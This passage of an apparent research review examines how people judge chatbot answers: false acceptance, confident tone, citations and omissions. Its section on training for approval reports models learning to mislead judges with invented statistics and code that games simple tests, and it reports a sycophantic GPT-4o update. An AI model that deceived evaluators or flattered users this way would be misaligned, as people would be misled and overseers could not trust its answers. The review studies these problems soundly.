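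Many crowdworkers were probably not reading closely, since it is hard to believe that hundreds of adults thought ten cups of coffee a day would relieve stress. Ties and careless clicks pull all the scores towards 1,000, and the crowdworkers' choices agreed with those of the better-educated raters hardly more than chance would produce (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The nearly equal scores are therefore weak evidence of what an interested user can recognise, and better evidence of what a developer gets from paying strangers to rate answers without asking them to check.

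### Errors that models made by themselves

Ordinary readers rarely know enough about medicine to catch a mistake in a medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that people had asked and doctors had answered on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians marked each of GPT-3's answers as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

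In the main comparison, 96 people without medical expertise each rated ten answers drawn from a mix of doctors' answers and both classes of GPT-3 answers, without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated its trustworthiness and completeness from 1 to 5. The completeness question also asked about satisfaction, so it combined two judgements that need to be measured separately.

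| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

None of the differences between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant. Participants were about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85 out of 5) as the doctors' (3.68). They also rated themselves no more inclined to search for more information after a low-accuracy answer than after a doctor's. The results section gives no rule about looking things up during the study.

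One exchange shows why a layperson might struggle to notice a false answer. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that it would not, since the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To a reader without medical training, this sounds as careful as the doctor's answer, even though the two disagree.

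The low-accuracy class includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, so the table doesn't show that people accept 87% of false medical answers. An answer fell into this class if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that GPT-3 had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians mark the same answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source marked GPT-3's answers lower. Some sound answers may therefore be in the low-accuracy class because the physicians distrusted a machine.

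The doctors' answers were also a weak baseline. They were quick forum replies, sometimes with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than either class of GPT-3's answers. Comparing GPT-3's high-accuracy answers with its low-accuracy ones avoids that problem. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so they distinguished between the two only slightly.

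Programmers are better placed to notice false statements because they know the subject and can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and gave them to the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. The researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then tested whether 12 programmers, most of them students, would notice incorrect information in answers to eight of the questions.

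For each question, a participant saw ChatGPT's answer and the answer from Stack Overflow, in random order and with identical formatting. Kabir and colleagues encouraged participants to search the web, read documentation and run the code, but not to use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. Participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers.

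This rate is high for people who had relevant skills, were allowed to check, and could see a human answer beside the one they were checking. An ordinary user has only the chatbot's answer. But the participants were limited to about four minutes to examine two answers and fill in the ratings, which made errors harder to catch. With so few people and questions, the true rate could be well above or below 39%.

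Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. Kabir and colleagues had selected five questions that ChatGPT answered incorrectly and three that it answered correctly, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred would have been wrong even if they had ignored accuracy. The comparison used only 56 pairs of ratings, so the difference between 63% and 77% amounts to about three choices, which is weak evidence that errors made the answers more attractive.

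Participants rated ChatGPT's answers 3.21 out of 5 for correctness, far below the 4.41 they gave human answers, so they noticed that ChatGPT was less reliable overall. But they considered its answers about as comprehensive, rating them 3.98 compared with 3.89 for human answers.

Kabir and colleagues interviewed their 12 participants about the errors they had missed. Seven said the answers had seemed logical, insightful, comprehensive or easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise, and two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it wrote like a human. People can't always tell what misled them. The researchers found no significant relation between a participant's familiarity with a topic and the errors they overlooked, though a sample of 12 could easily fail to reveal one. Participants most often missed errors they could find only by running code or reading long documentation, which suggests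 that the effort of checking mattered as well as the writing.

### Answers trained to win approval

Nothing in particular in these experiments would have led the models to make errors that were hard to find. Training on human feedback could do so, because it rewards whatever raters approve of, including errors they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge the same model's answers before and after such training.

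Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model got a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. Three to five people without a time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. The researchers used small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and first trained them to imitate good examples.

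The researchers then trained the model for approval. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually try a program on a few simple inputs, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

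Finally, people judged answers the models gave before and after this training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The judges stated how confident they were that each answer was right, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Judges earned more money for correct judgements. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

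| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues summarise these results as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but the figures are percentage points. In relative terms, false acceptance rose by 59% in the first row and by 62% in the last.

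The training barely improved the answers, but judges approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of them, depending on the task and reward. The judges put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for reading both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

In the first version of the reading task, training the model made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more generous towards all answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points, while the judges' errors rose by 15.6 points. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, judges must have accepted more wrong answers (about 10.8% of all answers) and also rejected more right ones (about 4.8%). After the training, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than they would have by tossing a coin. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly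 all of the change came from accepting more faulty programs.

The judges' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end, which revealed that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so judges relied on running it rather than reading it. They thought of three to five tests, and faulty programs often passed them all.

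Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled judges far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not the training method in general. It is less certain how far the result applies to today's assistants, because the models were small, each learned a single task, and the programming reward depended on just two easy tests. Commercial developers can combine human approval with better checks. The time limits also matter, since judges with an hour per program would have thought of more tests, but most people who click a thumbs-up button spend much less than three minutes judging the answer.

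### Errors that users catch

In most of these experiments, people noticed many of the errors. Nahar's participants rated genuine answers highest, answers with minor errors lower, and answers with major errors lowest. Kabir's programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. Before the model was trained for approval, Wen's programming judges rejected about 70% of the faulty programs. But the advantage of true answers can be very small. Warren and colleagues measured only a narrow gap, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people's ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones was near chance.

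Unlike most participants in experiments, users in real conversations know their own situation and often try out the answer, so their objections can contain information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined how useful such objections are. They took a public collection of real chats and extracted replies in which users rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for clarification. They used a language model to remove personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, and kept 1,000 cases.

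Two models then revised the original answers, once with the user's feedback and once with only a request to improve the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, dealt with the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26% of cases. So in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, the user had noticed something that the model did not fix without the feedback.

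Another language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem by checking whether it addressed the feedback. Revisions written with the feedback were bound to score better on this test, even where the user was mistaken. People who judged a sample of the revisions from real chats agreed only weakly with the model (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Feedback also helped with artificial errors, and that result is firmer because agreement was 0.81, but a language model wrote that feedback in place of a user.

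Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that automatic grading can hide the value of users' corrections. They took the real cases where only the revision with feedback had dealt with the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better revision. It chose the one with feedback in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

These results are compatible with high false acceptance rates, because a conversation contains a correction only if the user noticed a problem and mentioned it. The museum user's chat contains no correction, so it would not have entered the collection. Such feedback can be valuable, but it doesn't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

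### The signs users look for

After rating the answers, 71% of Nahar's participants said they had judged content false because it made claims they could not verify, while 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Only the last two are faults a reader can find without outside knowledge. An unverifiable claim may well be true, like the ticket price in the museum reply.

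Students describe similar methods. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations, and sorted the 96 usable comments. In 54% of them, students said they relied on their own impression of the answer. Most often they noticed that it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, or "when it talks nonsense", as one wrote. Others became suspicious when an answer was too general, too long or off topic, or when it gave no sources.

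The remaining 46% of the comments described some form of verification. About 70% of these involved an outside check, such as consulting lecture slides or a book, or running the code. The other 30% involved asking the same model again, for instance about its sources or confidence. Repeating a question can reveal a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But a model can also repeat its mistake, as students in the survey complained. These percentages don't show what proportion of students verify answers, because a student could make several comments. They also don't show how often students verify answers, because students were asked how they identify hallucinations, not what they do with an ordinary answer.

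A broader survey suggests that users outside universities also rely mainly on impressions to spot false statements. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Among those who said they had, 58% named poor content as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

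Such surveys can only count the errors people noticed. Someone who spots every hallucination and someone who has spotted only an absurd one would both say they had encountered hallucinations, while someone who believes every false answer would say they never had. One of Ryser's participants recognised this problem, saying, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The methods people report using to catch errors may also work less well than they think, because they know when a method caught an error but not when it missed one.

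People who judge an answer by impression are more likely to notice errors that make it strange, such as flute yoga or an argument that changes sides, than a wrong date in an otherwise sensible paragraph. The experiments by Nahar, Wu, Kabir, Shekar and Wen used answers from models dating from 2020 to early 2024. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to newer models, since those still hallucinate, but the share of errors that people notice could change. If newer models make fewer absurd or contradictory statements, a larger share of their remaining errors will be plausible ones, such as wrong dates, and users may notice a smaller proportion of errors even as the total number falls.

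## How confidence, length, tone and citations affect judgements of truth

Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge whether to believe it by signs such as how easily it reads, how sure the writer sounds, how much it explains and whether it names sources. This is often sensible with human writers, because someone who knows a town's history can usually say more about it, hesitates less and can say where the information came from. But a language model can produce a long, confident paragraph with references whether or not the facts are right.

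The effect of a sign such as assured wording depends on how much it raises belief and whether it is more common in true answers than in false ones. If it were equally common in both, readers who trusted it would believe more true answers and more false ones, and would be no better at spotting errors. If it were more common in false answers, trusting it would make readers worse at spotting errors.

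### Text that is easy to read

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder statements true at about chance level and the easier ones significantly more often, although a statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true.

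The effect was small, with a d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.13. If judgements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgement of an easy-to-read statement would be more favourable than one of a hard-to-read statement about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference. Parks and Toth (2006) varied how easy the print was to read and reported an effect of 0.12 for a combination of conditions. Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 70 studies and found that people rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones, with a d of 0.49, or about 64% on the same conversion. Users might likewise come to believe a wrong year that a chatbot repeats whenever they ask about it, though none of these experiments involved chatbots.

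People seem to learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and they can also learn the opposite. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants first went through a learning phase in which easier statements tended to be false, and afterwards they were more likely to judge easy statements false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that people learned this reversal less readily when repetition made the statements easy than when colour did. Chatbot users could in principle learn to distrust polished writing too, but only if they found out which answers were wrong, and the museum user, who learned of the Monday closure on arriving, may never learn that the year was also wrong.

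A chatbot's true and false sentences normally appear in the same type, so colour and contrast can't distinguish them. These experiments are good evidence that people treat ease as a sign of truth, but they don't measure how much well-written prose adds to belief in a chatbot's answer, which could be more or less than 0.13.

### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues tested confident wording in the follow-up experiment where crowdworkers overlooked most of the factual errors. Five models available in 2023 wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to replies. The models had hidden instructions to write some of these cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Further instructions were to use simple or complex language, and the rest of the answers had no such instruction.

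As before, separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors and gave overall scores, while a third group rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. But an instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the figures below exclude refusals.

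| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked such errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. Crowdworkers also marked misrepresentations of the request less often in assertive answers (2.6%) than in cautious ones (8.5%), while the researchers found them more often in assertive answers (19.3% compared with 14.6%). Hosking and colleagues noted that cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual mistakes.

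The rates in the right-hand column are based on few answers. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, and the three rates correspond to roughly 6, 12 and 14 answers with errors. Those numbers are too small to establish that assertive answers were less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an answer's tone as they checked it. It is safer to conclude that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, although there was no sign that those answers contained fewer.

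Complex language did not have the same effect on judgements of truth. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, not a significant difference, and the researchers also found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers. However, both assertive and complex wording hid repetition. The researchers marked 10.5% of assertive answers as repetitive, while crowdworkers marked only 1.2%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because people can notice repetition without looking anything up. Assertive wording may have made the crowdworkers read less critically in general.

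Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The wording of the question probably raised the correlation for assertiveness. The third group's instructions called this trait "persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive an answer was, and people are likely to find a good answer persuasive even if its tone is mild. As Hosking and colleagues point out, the correlation also doesn't show what caused what.

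### Long explanations and stated doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and the probability of the chosen answer is a measure of its confidence. Chat users normally see only the text, not this probability, so the experiment tested how much of the model's uncertainty they could pick up from the wording.

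The 301 American participants in the two main experiments each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, which participants were told not to look up. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the answers were less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

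In the first experiment, the models wrote their explanations in their ordinary style. The discrimination column shows how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration error is the typical distance between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Discrimination, people | Discrimination, model | Calibration error, people | Calibration error, model |
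|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

People were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated the two much better, so the explanations left out information that could have helped readers. People's calibration was much better on the trivia questions than on the others, which shows that a person can have about the right level of trust in a model overall and still be unable to tell which of its answers to trust.

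Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it.

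In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. One question was what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it (the right answer is velocity). Participants read a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The wording showed the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model, and 9 for bare statements.

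Long explanations made readers more confident than short ones did, and short ones more than bare statements. But longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as good reasons should. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements; in the analysis, this difference was moderate evidence of no effect. The models had been told to explain an answer they had already chosen, and they could write a long explanation whether it was right or wrong.

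Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated confidence was deliberately uninformative. The same answer appeared with "I am sure" for some participants and "I am not sure" for others. Participants' confidence fell clearly from "sure" to "somewhat sure" and again to "not sure", for every model and both types of question. In the longer versions, the instruction to sound unsure changed the argument as well as the tone. One short explanation of the cart question opened with doubts about velocity and ended with a different option as the correct answer.

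Since people respond to stated doubt, it should help them if that doubt reflects the model's actual confidence. To estimate how much, the researchers reanalysed only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's probability was at most 0.65, "sure" when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between. Discrimination in these judgements was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, which closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between people's original level and the model's own. Calibration error also fell for all three.

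These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above 0.59. No participant used an assistant whose wording followed its confidence throughout, and people who did might come to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not improve, though they could not check doubtful answers elsewhere, as readers outside the experiment can.

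### Why confident medical advice did not win more trust

A medical study seems to contradict these results. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that the accuracy of a chatbot's advice had the largest effect on trust and that its tone had little. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They had an AI tool write the exchanges, some confident and others tentative, with or without a disclaimer. The two researchers classed the advice as accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five, but did not have a clinician check this.

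Participants did well compared with those in most experiments on false statements. Across the five inaccurate exchanges, participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 23% of responses and disagreed in 58%, and the rest were neutral. For accurate advice, they agreed in 75% of responses. They trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for age, gender, health literacy and previous use of chatbots.

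The errors were probably easy to notice. One inaccurate reply told the user to ignore recurring heartburn because it is never dangerous. Another attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. More people believed the headache reply (36%) than the heartburn reply (11%), even though the headache reply was more tentative. Many adults know that symptoms like these can be serious, whereas a wrong dose of labetalol would have been harder to notice. The strong relation between accuracy and trust therefore shows that people respond to accuracy when they can see it.

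The evidence on tone is weaker still, because participants did not notice the difference in tone. Each participant rated on a seven-point scale how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice. The table averages the published results for each kind of exchange.

| Advice | Intended tone | Exchanges | Sounded confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
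| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

The confident and tentative replies in Denecke and Gabarron's study sounded about equally confident, so the study was unlikely to find an effect of confidence on trust. Readers may not notice a word like "probably", whereas Steyvers's participants read a plain statement that the model was not sure. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge that, unlike Hosking and colleagues, they did not check in advance that the tone differed.

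Accurate replies scored over a point higher on perceived confidence than inaccurate ones, although some of the inaccurate ones were bluntly worded. People who disbelieved the advice seem to have marked down its confidence too, which looks like a halo effect in the opposite direction from the one in Hosking's experiment. Studies that correlate how confident readers thought an answer sounded with how much they believed it may therefore overestimate the effect of tone on belief.

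The difference between the last two rows could come from the complaints just as well as from people being more willing to follow bad advice when it is tentative, because there were only five inaccurate exchanges, each about a different complaint. All participants also saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious as they went along.

The disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% in exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to nearly 90% in those without. This comparison is weak evidence, because the exchanges also differed in the seriousness of the complaint and the quality of the advice, and the disclaimers varied in wording. Nahar and colleagues provide better evidence because they showed the same answers with and without a warning. They found that the warning modestly improved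 people's ability to spot errors.

### References that few people open

Unlike confidence, length or tone, a citation gives readers a way to check the answer. If the museum reply had linked to the museum's website, the user could have found the right year and the closing day. But a link can also reassure people who never open it.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested how reliable the citations were in four services that answered questions with links to web pages. They put 1,450 questions to each service in February and March 2023. Their 34 trained raters recorded how far they agreed that each response was helpful and informative, the study's measure of perceived utility, before opening the cited pages to check whether they supported the text.

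| Service | Perceived utility, out of 5 | Citations that supported their statement | Statements fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The service with the most accurate citations had the lowest utility rating, and the one with the least accurate citations had the highest. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and utility. This is not decisive, because it matches the correlation of the four pairs of averages in the table, and four services can differ in many other ways. Their utility ratings also differed by at most 0.28 points out of 5.

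Services with worse citations probably got higher utility ratings because they departed further from their sources, which could make their replies more relevant but less well supported. Liu and colleagues found that Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the other services did. A copied sentence nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced accurate statements about biological evolution. Raters also judged utility before examining the links, as ordinary users generally do, so faulty citations could not lower the utility ratings.

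*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection and gives a better idea of how citations relate to people's choices. Visitors to a public website put their own questions to two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the response they preferred. Between March and May 2025 the site gathered more than 12,000 votes on 13 models. The researchers used a regression to relate the votes to differences between the two responses. Longer responses won more often (coefficient 0.33), as did responses with more citations (0.21). The effect of length was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

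A language model then sorted the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In either case, a one-unit difference on the study's normalised scale would raise a response's chance of winning against an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

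If users regularly opened the links, supporting citations should have counted for much more than irrelevant ones. The two counted almost equally, which suggests that users were responding to the presence of citations. But a model that searches more widely may both write a better response and pick up more stray references, and the regression can't rule that out. The language model may also have mislabelled some citations, which would bring the two coefficients closer together. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the subject and only subtly failed to support the claim, so even a user who glanced at them might have been satisfied.

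People did pay some attention to where a citation led. Responses that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media tended to get more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected responses and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for current events. Users can see a website's name without opening the page, so this preference does not show that they checked the sources.

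Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that people penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match their reference lists. They analysed two existing collections in which researchers with access to the cited sources chose between answers to scientific questions. In the smaller one, ResearchQA, answers had numbers such as "[3]" in the text and a list of references at the end. Sometimes a number had no entry in the list, or an entry had no number in the text. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than the other was about 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen.

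These raters were specialists with doctoral training, and they could see that reference 7 was missing without opening a source. The irrelevant citations in Search Arena looked normal until someone read the pages they linked to, so the two results are compatible. The analysis covers only 169 comparisons between the same two models, which leaves the size of the penalty uncertain.

Hou and colleagues' other main result is harder to reconcile with Search Arena. In both collections, people preferred answers with fewer citations, by 3.5 percentage points in the larger collection of 12,249 comparisons and 6.5 in ResearchQA. They also preferred more varied citations, by 1.8 and 11.7 points. The measure of variety was Shannon entropy:

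variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources give a variety of 2, while eight citations split equally between two sources give 1. The preference for fewer citations applies when variety is held constant, so it may partly be a dislike of repeated references to the same few papers. Search Arena's analysis did not separate the number of citations from their variety. Its users were also members of the public asking all kinds of questions, whereas scientists may find a sentence with five references tiresome.

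These three studies measured usefulness or overall preference, and none asked people whether they believed an answer. Belief can influence the ratings and votes, but so can much else. Irrelevant citations may win votes by making a response look true, but they could also make it look thorough or well researched to someone who has no view on its truth.

### When approval becomes a training target

Developers who train on these judgements risk teaching a model to produce the signs of a true answer instead of true answers. Hosking and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their data and found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for a given score, although Cohere had also used preference scores in training, with a different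 method.

The models' replies about how to make sloe gin show the contrast. When told to be cautious, Command 52B wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Llama 2 began with "Oh my" and declined to help on the grounds that it might encourage something harmful. When told to be assertive, Command 52B gave a plain recipe, while Llama 2 called the drink a classic and introduced itself as a knowledgeable assistant that would be delighted to help.

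Hosking and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in size, training data and developer as well as in the use of reinforcement learning. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose model came out best. The comparison does show that a model can score highly without an assertive tone, as Command 52B did. A proper test of reinforcement learning's effect would train the same model with and without it. Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training for approval, and found that people accepted more wrong answers afterwards.

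Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal probabilities warrant. One is that people prefer longer, detailed explanations, and training on their choices passes that preference on to the model. The other, which does not involve human feedback, is that a language model chooses each word to fit the words before it, so once it has given an answer, the most fitting continuation is an argument for that answer. If the second reason is right, better ratings alone would not fix the problem. Their experiments did not test either reason.

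In a well-known case from a commercial product, the problem was agreement with the user more than assertive wording. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

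OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI reported that before release, automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good.

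## Why missing information is hard to rate

Readers can see an assured tone, a long explanation or a row of citations, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from it, but an omission, such as the Monday closure in the museum reply, gives them nothing to see. Completeness is also a looser idea than truth. People may use the word to mean that an answer covers every part of the question, that it includes facts the user needs but did not know to ask for, or simply that it goes into a lot of detail.

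Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove mould from bathroom tiles with bleach, and how long to leave it on. The reply is to mix one part household bleach with nine parts cold water, spray the tiles from top to bottom, wait ten minutes, scrub the joints with a stiff nylon brush and rinse. This answers both parts of the question in detail but omits the warning to keep bleach away from other cleaning products, some of which react with it to release toxic gas. A second reply might be: "Dilute the bleach, leave it on for ten minutes, and never combine it with another cleaner." This also answers both parts and includes the warning, but leaves out how much water to use.

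Someone who gives the first reply 5 for completeness and the second 3 is mostly rating detail. Someone who knows about the gas might give the opposite scores. Asking raters only how complete an answer is can't distinguish between these two people, and the difference affects results. In Huang's study, for instance, thoroughness helped predict caregivers' satisfaction, but comprehensiveness added almost nothing.

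### Half the information can feel like all of it

A user can tell from a reply whether it covers every part of their question and how detailed it is, but not whether it leaves out a warning they have never heard of.

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people notice that they have only part of a story. In June 2023, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. The full article, which 252 of them read, had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read a version with only the neutral point and one side's arguments.

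People who had read four of the seven points rated their information just as adequate as people who had read all seven. The average rating was 0.69, and the difference between the groups was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The scale combined the quantity of information with its relevance, importance, believability and trustworthiness, so it doesn't measure completeness alone. But participants also rated whether they understood enough of the key details, and those ratings averaged about two-thirds of the maximum in both groups. Participants said they still had some questions, so they didn't think they knew everything, but their doubts bore little relation to how much information was missing.

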